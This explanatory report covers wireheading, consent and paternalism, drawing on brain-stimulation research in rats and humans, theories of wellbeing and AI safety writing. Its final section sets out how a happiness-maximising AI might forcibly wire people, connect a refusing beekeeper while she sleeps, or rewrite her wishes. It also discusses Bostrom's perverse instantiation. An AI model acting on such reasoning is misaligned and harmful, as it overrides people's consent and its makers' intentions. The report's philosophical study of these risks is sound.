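# Wireheading, consent and paternalism: how a benevolent AI should treat people who do or do not want artificial pleasure

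## What is wireheading, and what choices would it put before a benevolent AI?

Wireheading means producing pleasure in a person by acting directly on the brain's reward system, instead of through normal sources such as food, company or finishing a piece of work. The "wire" is an electrode. WordWeb's dictionary entry for *wirehead* similarly describes stimulating the brain's pleasure centres to bypass natural sources of satisfaction. Some writers use the term more broadly. Tomasik (2014) counts any faking of the brain's reward signals, including by a drug that mimics them. *Wireheading Done Right*, a defence of the practice, applies the word to beings who have changed their "reward architecture" to be happy all the time. Wireheading is the extreme case of artificial pleasure, which is any pleasure that comes from a technique and not from the events or achievements it usually accompanies.

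In this report, a benevolent AI is one that aims at the good of the people it affects, whatever theory of that good it holds. If such an AI could produce intense pleasure cheaply and reliably, it would have to decide who should get it and how much weight to give what people said about it.

The science fiction writer Larry Niven did much to popularize the idea, drawing on real experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. The magazine *Galaxy* published his novella "The Organleggers" in January 1969, and later printings are titled "Death by Ecstasy". Police find a former asteroid miner, Owen Jennison, grinning and starved to death in a Los Angeles apartment, with a cord running from the wall to a small black cylinder in the top of his head. In the opening pages, which appear on AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page, the narrator identifies the cylinder as a "droud",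 a current addict's transformer. The word "wirehead" may be slightly newer than the novella, to which it is usually attributed. One contributor to a forum thread, *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, only skimmed the 1969 text but found "current addiction" rather than "wirehead", which they did find in a 1973 Niven story. Others in the thread trace the word to William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* of 1959.

Niven also made consent part of the plot. According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), everyone in his world who chooses to have a droud installed knows that addiction will follow, so people hold addicts responsible for their own ruin. Jennison's friend, a detective, cannot believe that Jennison chose it, and the mystery is whether somebody else wired him up. Niven's *Ringworld* novels add the tasp, a device that stimulates the pleasure centre from a distance without an implant. In those novels,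 using it on someone without asking is a violation, however pleasant the experience.

AI researchers also use "wireheading" to mean a machine tampering with its own reward signal, for example by rewriting its code so that the signal is always at its maximum. That raises the problem of whether the machine will do its job, which is separate from whether a person should have pleasure on demand.

### From mood drugs to permanent bliss

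A drug that lifts someone's mood for an evening is at the mild end of the range. The effect is moderate and temporary, and the person still goes to work and argues with her sister. Tomasik reports a friend's remark that whole societies are already drifting towards wireheading through junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control, all of which satisfy old drives without serving survival. This seems partly right, but a word that covers both a film and Jennison's cylinder is too broad to be much help to an AI deciding what to hand out.

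In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a drug called soma keeps the population content. *Wirehead Hedonism*, which argues for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, treats soma as a damaging stereotype that has impoverished people's idea of what lifelong happiness could be.

A person living in a simulation loses contact with the world, and the simulated life need not be more pleasant, minute by minute, than a good ordinary one. The best-known version is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. Tomasik describes a variant that makes you falsely believe that you, your family and the world are all perfectly happy. Even if the decision to enter is reversible, someone who thinks the world is perfect and does not know he is in a machine has no reason to try to leave.

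*whats wrong with being wirehead* (2013) describes permanent maximal stimulation, a euphoria with no fullness, fatigue or decline, in which a computer adjusts the current so that each moment is more pleasurable than any conceivable alternative. Ordinary pleasures fade, and Tomasik suggests this is useful because a creature that learned from reward and never got bored might keep exploiting a single source until it died of exhaustion or dehydration. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* makes the same point about people, that the habit is not self-limiting. It also warns that governments might be unable to restrict the supply of methods that need no surgeon, such as plants carrying a gene for morphine or electromagnetic fields acting on the brain.

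Artificial pleasure does not have to be strong, permanent and isolating all at once. *Wireheading Done Right* proposes a system meant to avoid the known pitfalls of present methods, and we can imagine a person whose mood never drops but who still raises children and reads the news. An AI could also feed and wash someone under maximal stimulation. That care would have saved Jennison's life, but it would not have given him back his friends or made him want to unplug.

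### What is good for a person

Whether any of this would be good for someone depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers use the word to mean what is ultimately good for a person, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of something that does not qualify, because it is valuable only as a means to something else.

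The standard division into three families of theory comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his wording before arguing for a more expansive map:

- Hedonism: what is best for someone is what would make his life happiest. Only pleasure is good for him in itself, and only pain is bad.
- Desire theory: what is best for someone is what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life.
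- Objective-list theory: some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not they please him or he wants them.

A father might hear from his daughter every Sunday that her bakery is thriving, when it closed in March. He is proud of her and will never find out. Hedonism implies that his life is going exactly as well as if the bakery were open. On a desire theory, it is going worse, because he wanted her to succeed, not just to hear that she had. An objective-list theorist can add that he lacks knowledge, and perhaps some of the closeness he thinks he has with her, and that this is bad for him even if he would rather not know.

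Theorists within each family disagree. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew more and had longer to reflect. Objective lists differ in length, and many include pleasure.

None of this implies how anyone should act. Hedonistic utilitarianism does, because it adds to hedonism the claim that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. But a hedonist about wellbeing could still hold that nobody may force pleasure on anyone.

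### Consent and paternalism

A dentist who pulls a tooth would be committing assault if the patient had not agreed to it. As *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* explains, competent adults can use consent to permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Consent permits the act only if it is valid, which requires that the patient be able to decide, agree voluntarily, and understand what he is authorising. A patient does not validly consent if he is still groggy from a sedative, thinks he is agreeing to a cleaning, or signs because his brother has threatened to throw him out otherwise. Consent is also invalid if it is obtained by manipulation, which means influencing someone by bypassing his reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it instead of giving him reasons.

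A recorded "yes" is weak evidence that these conditions hold. The article *Informed Consent* on Encyclopedia.com lists disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself as the elements bioethicists look for. It also reports polls in which most American physicians took informed consent to mean a signed form or a disclosure. An AI that collected millions of agreements could similarly mistake a recorded "yes" for informed consent.

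Over the twentieth century, informed consent replaced a medical ethos in which patients trusted that the doctor knew best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. In research, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in response to the Nazi experiments. A benevolent AI makes the older ethos harder to reject, because the AI might really know best, at least about what would give people pleasure.

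Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The common example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. Nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force, because he may not know about the damage. If he learns of it and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) explains that on the soft view, paternalism can be justifiable only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold the man back even if he fully understood what he was doing.

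Liberals have two main objections to hard paternalism. Arneson describes one as practical (a policy of interfering does more harm than good in the long run) and the other as an appeal to a right of autonomy, which interference violates even when it turns out well. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds a similar pair in Mill and argues that the utilitarian reasoning can support only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. The practical objection rests in large part on how often officials and relatives misjudge what is good for other people. An AI that made this mistake less often would weaken the practical objection but not the appeal to autonomy.

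### Four cases

Suppose an AI can offer people a device that gives them permanent, intense pleasure, and that the AI will keep their bodies healthy. What the AI should do seems to depend on the person and on which theory of wellbeing the AI holds.

Suppose a competent adult understands the offer and refuses it. According to hedonism, her refusal does not change what would be good for her. If the device would give her more pleasure over her lifetime than she would otherwise have, she is better off connected, despite a little fright at the start. An AI that followed hedonistic utilitarianism would also count her family's grief and the loss of the good she would have done for others. If the benefits still outweighed the harms, it would apparently have to connect her. On a desire theory, the AI should leave her alone because she wants to avoid life in the device, though a theorist who counts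 only informed wishes would discount a refusal based on a mistake. An objective-list theorist would probably also side with her, because she would lose friendship, knowledge and achievement, but her refusal itself would matter only if autonomy were on the list. If she instead refused a mild drug that would leave her friendships and work intact, a list that included pleasure might favour giving it to her secretly.

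**When a person asks for wireheading**, the hedonist would recommend what the person already wants, so it seems the AI should say yes. The difficulty is now for the objective-list theorist, because the losses are the same as before but the person has accepted them. An AI that acted on such a list would refuse someone who met every condition of valid consent.

Desire theory favours granting the request, but people want more than one thing. Tomasik models a parent's motives as a sum, with a weight of 1 on her own happiness and 0.5 on the happiness of each of two children. He argues that people would decline an experience machine because it would satisfy only the part of the sum that concerns their own happiness. In a plain sum, though, whether they should decline depends on the amounts. Suppose the device raises the parent's happiness by 10 units and lowers each child's by 4. The weighted total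 changes by 10 − 2 − 2 = +6, so she has reason to ask for it. If it lowers each child's happiness by 12, the total changes by 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, and asking for it would go against her wishes taken together. In this invented example, the same request could fit her overall wishes or conflict with them, so an AI could not infer a person's desires from a single request.

**A person who cannot answer** might be an infant, or a man with advanced dementia who has left no instructions. The category should be narrow. Hawkins and Charland (2020) note in *Decision-Making Capacity* that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions. An AI that respected this presumption could not place someone in the category because her answer was odd. A hedonist will readily favour stimulation, especially if the person is in pain. A desire theorist would look for earlier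 wishes, which the man may have had but the infant has not. An objective-list theorist would give most weight to the prognosis. Permanent stimulation would deprive the infant of a lifetime of friendship and learning, but for a man who will never again recognise anyone, pleasure may be the greatest good still available.

Whether giving pleasure to someone who has no will in the matter counts as paternalism depends on the definition. An archived 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines the term as interference with people "against their will", which excludes this case. If paternalism means acting without consent, the case may well be included.

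**An AI might face a person who refuses artificial pleasure but could be changed so that she agrees.** The AI could give her a free trial that left her craving more, exploit her loneliness for a year, or edit her wishes directly, and afterwards she would sincerely agree. Samachson's *The Addicts*, a science fiction story from the early 1950s, describes a human who plans something similar. Jim Palmer, a lighthouse keeper on an asteroid, is addicted to a drug called marak and plans to addict his wife too. He sees her as an unfortunate woman whom he loves and has a duty to make happy (text at Project Gutenberg). The drug will also hasten her death, which he regards as a coincidence.

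On hedonism, changing her wishes looks better than forcing her, since it removes the fright and the resentment. On a desire theory, the verdict depends on which desires count, because the change goes against her present wishes but satisfies the ones it would give her. Tomasik draws the same distinction for machines, noting that an agent that scores an action by the standards it will hold afterwards can choose to rewrite those standards and give itself a perfect score. Parfit's phrase "throughout his life" does not obviously help the refuser, because forty contented years in the device might outweigh the years in which she wanted to stay out of it. An objective-list theorist would count the same losses as in a forced connection, and a further one if the AI had changed her mind by giving her false beliefs. On the day she agreed, she could be competent, fully informed and under no threat, so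 the doubt about her consent would be about how she came to want the device.

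## What has direct stimulation of the brain done to those who received it?

Every case so far has assumed that the device gives its user intense pleasure for as long as it is on. Experimenters have been sending electric current into the reward systems of animals since 1953, and of people since at least the 1950s. Their subjects often worked very hard to get more stimulation, but it is much less clear that they enjoyed it.

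### Rats that stimulated themselves

Late in 1953, at McGill University in Montreal, the psychologist James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. He let a rat with an electrode in its brain wander around an enclosure about five feet square, and pressed a button to send in a weak current whenever it approached one corner. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s, the experimenter more or less expected the rat to start avoiding the corner, but it kept coming back. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), a biographical memoir, recounts that Olds went home and announced a real discovery, one that would not evaporate the next day. Nobody definitively verified where the electrode was, but *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) reports that X-ray images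 put its tip in or near the septal area, a region deep in the forebrain.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats control the current. Pressing a lever delivered a brief pulse to the brain and nothing else. The rats pressed about as often as animals do for natural rewards. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the researchers inferred from this that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

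*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. With the current off, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, it pressed 200 times or more in the first hour. Each press gave at most half a second of stimulation, and the rat had to let go and press again for more. The rate varied with the position of the electrode. It reached 7,000 presses an hour in part of the midbrain and often about 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger, thirst and sex, but only about 200 at the front of the forebrain. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of the sites and avoided the current at 11. Stimulation at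 the other 29 had no effect on motivation.

Olds considered that a rat in a small box might be pressing the pedal out of compulsion rather than to get the current, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats learned to go straight to it. Their average time on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on day one to 12 seconds on day four. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to earn three more at another. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to reach the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to reach food.

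Most rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus did not seem to get enough stimulation. One pressed a lever for it more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats will also choose the current over food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022). Rats with forebrain electrodes pressed less persistently. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the lever for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the lever all day.

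Psychologists then generally explained reward as relief from a drive such as hunger or pain. Olds thought his results contradicted this and gave some physiological support to the older, hedonistic view that pleasure motivates behaviour. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits him and Milner with linking pleasure to the brain. But Olds had measured how much rats would press a lever, run and tolerate pain to get stimulation, which doesn't directly show whether they felt pleasure.

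### Patients at Tulane and at home

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, ran the best-known programme of brain stimulation in humans. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* recounts his claim that current in the septal region could make homicidal mania, depression or delusions go away, sometimes for a long time. Most of his patients came from the back wards of the state mental hospital. His team drilled through their skulls with dental burrs and implanted electrodes, which stayed in for days at first and later for years.

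In 1963 Heath's group published an experiment modelled on the animal work. They implanted electrodes in eight brain structures of a 35-year-old man, classed each electrode as rewarding or aversive, and gave him a lever and a button. As he pressed, they changed which electrode each control activated and the strength of the stimulation. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, an article on the ethics of brain stimulation, treats this as a clear example of mind control.

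Heath's most famous patient is known as B-19. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, describe him as a 24-year-old gay man with temporal lobe epilepsy who had been repeatedly hospitalised for chronic suicidal depression. They report that septal stimulation produced pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation, and that they used these states to bring about heterosexual arousal and behaviour. According to the Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School’s controversial history of gay conversion therapy*, the researchers showed B-19 a pornographic film during stimulation and later hired a 21-year-old female sex worker, with whom he had sex after more stimulation. At one point B-19 controlled the stimulation himself with a button. By Heath's account, he pressed it some 1,500 times in a three-hour session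 (about once every seven seconds), reached an almost overwhelming euphoria, and protested vigorously when the staff disconnected him.

Horgan, who wrote the *Scientific American* article, reports Heath's claim that B-19 remained heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman. Heath had designed the treatment, and an affair with a woman would not show that it had changed whom B-19 was attracted to.

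Heath's work was unethical in several ways, starting with its purpose. He used pleasure to try to remove the sexual orientation of a suicidal man, known as B-19. Even if B-19 agreed, a depressed patient is poorly placed to refuse doctors who regard his sexuality as a symptom. Consent is also doubtful for the patients from the back wards, many of whom may not have been able to decide at all. Heath also ran drug experiments on prisoners, though accounts differ on how many people received which drugs. proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain* (2018) describes tests of LSD and bulbocapnine, which the article calls a brainwashing drug, on unwitting Black prisoners at Louisiana State Penitentiary, allegedly for the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains* mentions one prisoner in connection with the CIA's bulbocapnine and adds that Heath denied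 that test for decades. It describes the testing of psychoactive drugs on prisoners as a separate contract that followed a talk to the army. Prisoners who did not know they were subjects could not have consented.

For almost twenty years, nearly everyone who wrote about Tulane's brain stimulation programme praised it. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, dates the sharp public criticism to the early 1970s. In 2005, Horgan asked Tulane for permission to see Heath's films of his patients under stimulation but did not get it.

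A case that Portenoy and colleagues published in 1986 is in some ways closer to what an AI would offer, because the patient took her stimulator home and could use it as she liked. Although nobody had intended this, she spent entire days stimulating herself and neglected her family and hygiene. By the time her family stepped in, she had an open sore on her finger from adjusting the current.

### Wanting and liking

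Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, argues that "reward" covers two processes in the brain that can occur separately. Wanting, in his technical sense, is being driven towards something, and liking is enjoying it. When a rat presses a lever, we can tell that it wants what it gets, but not whether it likes it. Inferring pleasure from the rat's enthusiasm seemed safe because wanting and liking usually occur together.

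To measure liking, experimenters needed a test that does not require the animal to seek anything. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015) describes the standard test, in which the experimenter runs a liquid directly into a rat's mouth and records the movements of its face and paws. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while bitter quinine makes them gape and rub their chins. Human infants, apes and horses react to tastes in comparable ways. The reactions depend on the rat's bodily state and past experience as well as on the taste. A rat normally gapes at very salty water, but one whose body is short of salt reacts to the same water as if it were pleasant, and a rat that has been sick after drinking sugar water will gape at sugar.

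With this test, experimenters could change wanting and watch what happened to liking:

| What the experimenters did to rats | Seeking and eating | Liking reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran current through the lateral hypothalamus | Rats ate over four times as much | No increase, and if anything more disgust |
| Destroyed or blocked the dopamine system | Rats ate less or stopped altogether | No change |
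| Damaged the central amygdala of salt-starved rats | Rats stopped seeking or swallowing salty water | Still shifted from disgust to liking |
| Injected an opioid drug into the rear of the ventral pallidum | Rats ate more | Large increase |
| Injected a drug that blocks the transmitter GABA anywhere in the ventral pallidum | Rats ate more | No change |

The lateral hypothalamus is one of the brain areas that rats press most to stimulate. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested whether current there made food taste better, which some researchers thought might be part of why rats worked for it. The stimulated rats ate enormously but showed no more enjoyment of sugar than before. This shows that a huge increase in appetite can occur without any increase in enjoyment of the thing consumed. It doesn't quite prove that the current felt like nothing, since the rats may still have enjoyed the stimulation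 itself.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger that journalists still often call the pleasure chemical, seems to drive mostly wanting, not pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that makes dopamine surge, does not raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. With amphetamine, the size of the surge predicts how much people say they want more of the drug, but is a poor predictor of how much they say they like it.

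Opioids, including those the brain makes itself, seem to matter more for liking. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (2018), Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, and scanned their brains while they looked at erotic pictures or at symbols of rewards such as money. Naloxone reduced pleasure from the pictures more than from the symbols. It also lowered brain activity when the reward arrived but not while people anticipated it, as expected if the drug acts on enjoyment.

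*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes a large, widely distributed system for wanting and a smaller set of "hedonic hotspots" for liking. The hotspot in the rat's ventral pallidum is about 0.8 cubic millimetres, and an opioid that increases liking there suppresses it when injected into the front half of the same structure. An electrode placed in the general area of the reward system, as in the experiments of the 1950s and 1960s, therefore seems more likely to affect wanting than liking. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* raises the possibility that such stimulation merely sets off craving, and that the craving drives the frantic pressing.

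### Did anyone feel lasting pleasure?

The accounts of B-19 conflict. Moan and Heath reported pleasure and euphoria, based on what he told them and what they observed. BBC's *The science of addiction*, an article about wanting and liking, says he pressed the button again and again but expressed no delight in the sensation. It adds that Heath wondered at the time whether B-19 was simply bad at expressing his feelings. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a forum post that reviews the research, similarly concludes that the human transcripts in general mostly show wanting, and sometimes an unpleasant nervousness, though in a few cases the patients seem to have liked what they felt.

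Heath had a professional stake in euphoria, so his summary deserves some discount, but it is possible to be too sceptical. The Michigan review reports "extreme euphoria" in patients whose electrodes researchers believed were in the pathways where rats press a lever most vigorously for stimulation. It also reports pain relief or feelings of wellbeing from stimulation at other sites. Several patients with electrodes in the frontal lobes said they wanted to marry the investigator. The reviewers warned that these reports were limited.

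The best evidence that electrical stimulation of the brain can produce real pleasure comes from an epilepsy patient. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* (Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen, 2013) reports that stimulation on either side of the patient's brain produced orgasmic ecstasy on its own, and presents this as the first such case. Orgasmic ecstasy is hard to describe as mere craving, so it seems that stimulation can sometimes cause intense pleasure. But one patient's response to a test does not show that the feeling would last if the current stayed on.

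How long the pleasure lasts depends partly on tolerance, meaning that the same dose has less effect as someone keeps receiving it. In Olds's experiments, rats that had an hour of stimulation a day usually kept pressing the lever at the same pace for as many months as he tested them. One pressed steadily every day for eight months at a current fifteen times the minimum that worked. But if lever pressing measures wanting rather than pleasure, a steady pace is evidence only of steady wanting, and any pleasure could have faded in the first week without slowing the rats down.

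The slowdown in forebrain rats is also hard to interpret, but it looks more like being full after a meal than like lasting tolerance. It happened within a day of unlimited access, and rats that stopped after an hour were back at full speed the next day. B-19's electrodes were in the septal area, one of the regions where rats slowed down, so we can't infer from his three hours of enthusiasm what three weeks would have been like. Portenoy's patient kept adjusting her current, perhaps because each setting had stopped satisfying her or because she craved more of something that had never satisfied her much.

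Drug addiction suggests that wanting and liking can move in opposite directions. The BBC article describes addicts who still crave a drug that now gives them little or no pleasure, and whose craving flares up at the sight of a syringe or a spoon. The sensitisation of the dopamine system that underlies this craving can last half a lifetime in rats. If brain stimulation worked the same way, someone could stimulate themselves more every year while enjoying it less.

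### Stimulation as a treatment

Doctors now implant electrodes for more modest purposes. Some researchers hope that stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, a tract through the hypothalamus where rats vigorously press a lever to receive pulses, will relieve depression that has not responded to other treatments. *Dopamine and Beyond* presents the self-stimulating rat as the opposite of a depressed patient. The patient struggles to feel motivated to do things she used to find rewarding and expects little from the future, while the rat is energetic and eagerly anticipates the next pulse. On that account, wanting may be part of what the treatment restores. This would greatly benefit someone who cannot get out of bed, even if it added no pleasure itself, because she could go back to the things that please her.

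Too much stimulation can also affect a patient's mood and personality. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), 30 per cent of the researchers raised unwanted effects on personality and identity, including mania or its milder form, hypomania, in patients receiving stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They saw a particular difficulty with patients who do not recognise that their mental state is making it harder for them to function. Such a patient might report an excellent mood and object to any reduction in the current. At least one patient has asked his doctors to make him happier than they thought wise.

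### Demand as a sign of benefit

Suppose an AI offers two implants. Users of the first activate it 2,000 times a day, and users of the second 40 times. An AI that treats demand as a sign of benefit would give everyone the first. But if the first acts mainly on wanting and the second on a hedonic hotspot, the second might give far more pleasure, in which case the AI would have made a mistake even by the standards of hedonism.

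More data of the same kind would not help, because the stimulation itself raises demand. Rats work harder for a pulse of stimulation when they have just received one, which researchers call the priming effect. A person's thousandth press is therefore partly a result of the 999 before it, and should not count as independent evidence in the product's favor. The same could be true of chatbots that people want more but enjoy less.

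A desire theorist might reply that the users are at least getting what they want. That reply works only if wanting in Berridge's sense is the kind of desire that matters for wellbeing, which seems doubtful. An addict who feels pulled towards a drug he no longer enjoys may also want, more firmly and for better reasons, to be rid of the pull.

An AI could get better evidence than button presses by asking people how they feel during stimulation and again some days after it ends, and by checking what they have stopped doing in the meantime. Portenoy's patient used her stimulator very heavily while the rest of her life went very badly. Self-reports can also be hard to interpret, since even Heath, who was in the room with B-19, could not be sure whether the man felt no delight or could not describe it.

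Philosophers imagine a device much better than anything in these experiments. They stipulate that it gives intense pleasure, and in most versions the pleasure never fades. The rat hotspots suggest how someone might build it, but an opioid injected there makes sugar more enjoyable, which falls short of producing bliss in an animal that is tasting nothing. The researchers also had to place the drug within a fraction of a millimetre. An AI much better at neuroscience than we are might still find a way to build the device, but it would first have to show that people enjoyed it, and strong demand would not prove that they did.

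## Would an AI built to maximise happiness wirehead everyone?

Suppose an AI manages to build the philosophers' device and has good evidence that people enjoy it. If its makers have told it to produce as much happiness as possible, there is a short argument that it should connect everyone, including people who beg it not to:

1. Hedonism is true, so only pleasure and pain matter in themselves.
2. More pleasure is always better, whoever has it and however much there is already.
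3. Direct stimulation of the brain yields more pleasure per unit of resources than anything else.
4. A refusal has no weight of its own, and matters only through the pleasure and pain that follow from respecting or ignoring it.

An AI that accepted these premises and always did whatever led to the best total would wirehead everyone as soon as it could.

Even a very capable AI would have limited energy and materials, so the amount of pleasure it could produce would depend on how efficiently it used them. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary life uses 10 units of resources and yields 5 units of pleasure, or 0.5 per unit of resources. A stimulated brain that machines keep alive uses 1 unit and yields 50. The same resources would then produce a hundred times as much pleasure if the AI used them for stimulated brains.

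Suppose a town of 100 people has 1,000 units of resources and a total of 500 units of pleasure. If the AI connects everyone, total pleasure rises to 5,000 units, and they use only 100 units of resources. The AI can use the other 900 to grow and stimulate 900 more brains, which brings total pleasure to 50,000 units.

One resident, who keeps bees and likes her life, refuses to be connected. If the AI leaves her alone, her 10 units of resources yield 5 units of pleasure. The same resources could support ten stimulated brains, including hers, with 500 units of pleasure in total, so exempting her loses 495. Her terror and her sister's distress count against connecting her, but they would have to add up to more than 495 units to justify an exemption, and the AI could keep them small by acting while she was asleep. If the AI could not make new brains, or gave no weight to beings who do not exist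 yet, exempting her would lose only 45 units, but a strict maximiser would still not accept that loss.

The figure of 50 could be badly wrong without changing the result. If stimulation felt no better than an ordinary life, it would still yield 5 units of pleasure per unit of resources, ten times the ordinary rate, because a brain in a machine needs no house or bicycle. But if stimulation produces only craving, it yields no pleasure and the argument fails.

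### Smart's electrode operator

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart worked through much of this argument in 1973, without reference to AI. In his essay in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, he used Olds and Milner's rats as a model for a bald man of the future, with separate electrodes sticking out of his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. The man works a few hours a week and spends much of the rest of his time switching on the electrodes. Smart's first reaction was that this surely could not be what all our ethical planning was for. He then considered whether a hedonist could say the same.

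In ordinary life, hedonists have good reasons to prefer poetry to pushpin, a trivial game. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, called a pleasure "fecund" if it tends to lead to more pleasure. Smart describes two brothers. One is easy-going and thoroughly content. The other is ambitious and may be discontented, but he discovers a remedy or a farming method that lets countless easy-going people live in comfort. A hedonist can be very glad the second brother exists without thinking his state of mind is better than the first's.

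This defence of the higher pleasures depends on people still having useful work to do. Smart supposes that the operator does his full share at the office, then spends a few hours at the switch at home, with no ill effects. He also supposes that medicine, farming and engineering have improved so much that most people can spend most of their time at the switch. He concludes that a pure hedonist would have to call this society satisfactory. An AI that ran the farms and hospitals could create such a society, and nobody would then need the second brother's discoveries.

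Smart also applied the argument to animals. If a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, we should let the human population shrink and raise as many sheep as possible, keeping just enough people to look after them. He did not think this could become a practical issue, and added that anyone who favoured the idea would have no chance of getting it adopted, but a powerful enough AI would not need to persuade anyone.

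In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) take this idea much further. They imagine an unstoppable genie that follows hedonistic utilitarianism and fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience there is. If such a mind used 0.001 units of resources and produced 1 unit of pleasure (again, invented figures), it would produce 1,000 units of pleasure per unit of resources, twenty times as much as a stimulated human brain. The AI would then have no reason to keep the town's residents alive, connected or not. Wireheading everyone may therefore produce the most pleasure only if the AI has to work with human brains.

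Some people accept the conclusion and look forward to it. They think our suspicion of easy pleasure made sense while we had to explore and build things to survive, but will be out of date once an AI looks after us. On their view, the beekeeper is asking for resources that could keep others in bliss, and she would not mind losing her bees for long, because the AI could change her wishes so that she wanted bliss too. Whether the AI may do that is a separate question, but the position is consistent. If wishes matter only for the pleasure they lead to, there is nothing wrong with changing one that gets in the way of pleasure.

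Smart was more cautious about what our reluctance means. He wrote that we might be perfectly contented as electrode operators and still be annoyed today to hear that someone will force us to become operators tomorrow. He once had the opposite experience in a cable car. Hanging over a chasm, he fervently wished he had never got in. He had known when he bought the ticket that he would feel like this, but he would have been annoyed if the seller had refused him. So what we want beforehand can differ from what will content us afterwards, in either direction. Smart thought two utilitarians who disagreed about the operator would have an ultimate difference in attitude.

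### Did the AI misunderstand?

An AI built to maximise happiness could wirehead people in two ways, which writers on AI often confuse. The AI might misunderstand what its makers meant by "happiness", or its makers might have meant hedonistic utilitarianism and the AI might apply it correctly. We can tell which has happened by asking whether a convinced hedonistic utilitarian would be disappointed with the result.

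The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known source for the misunderstanding. His *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The danger is that the AI will find a high-scoring outcome its makers never had in mind. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Perverse instantiation* defines as satisfying an AI's goals in ways contrary to its programmers' intentions.

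An article published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes his examples. If programmers tell the AI to make us smile, it paralyses our faces. If they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make us happy, it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres and leaves them running on a permanent "bliss loop". A hedonist would be disappointed with the first two results, because a fixed smile is not a pleasure, but would accept the bliss loop, provided the bliss was real.

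Something similar happened to the mathematician George Dantzig, with much less at stake. He had a computer work out the best weight-loss diet for him, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. His wife could laugh this off because the computer only printed recipes, but an AI that acted on its own answers might carry out a bad one before anyone could reject it.

How far an AI strayed from what its makers intended would depend on how they specified pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm compare two specifications. If the makers define pleasure as the "gloss" that hedonic hotspots add to a sensation, the AI could add as much gloss as possible to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains so that lying motionless on the ground was ecstasy. If they define it as any reward signal, the AI could build trillions of tiny minds and raise each one's signal to the highest number it could hold. Because wanting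 and liking often occur separately, those minds might feel no pleasure at all. *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of Bostrom's book, gives an example in which the AI fills vats with human dopamine circuits and doses them with bliss-inducing chemicals. Those circuits might not feel pleasure either.

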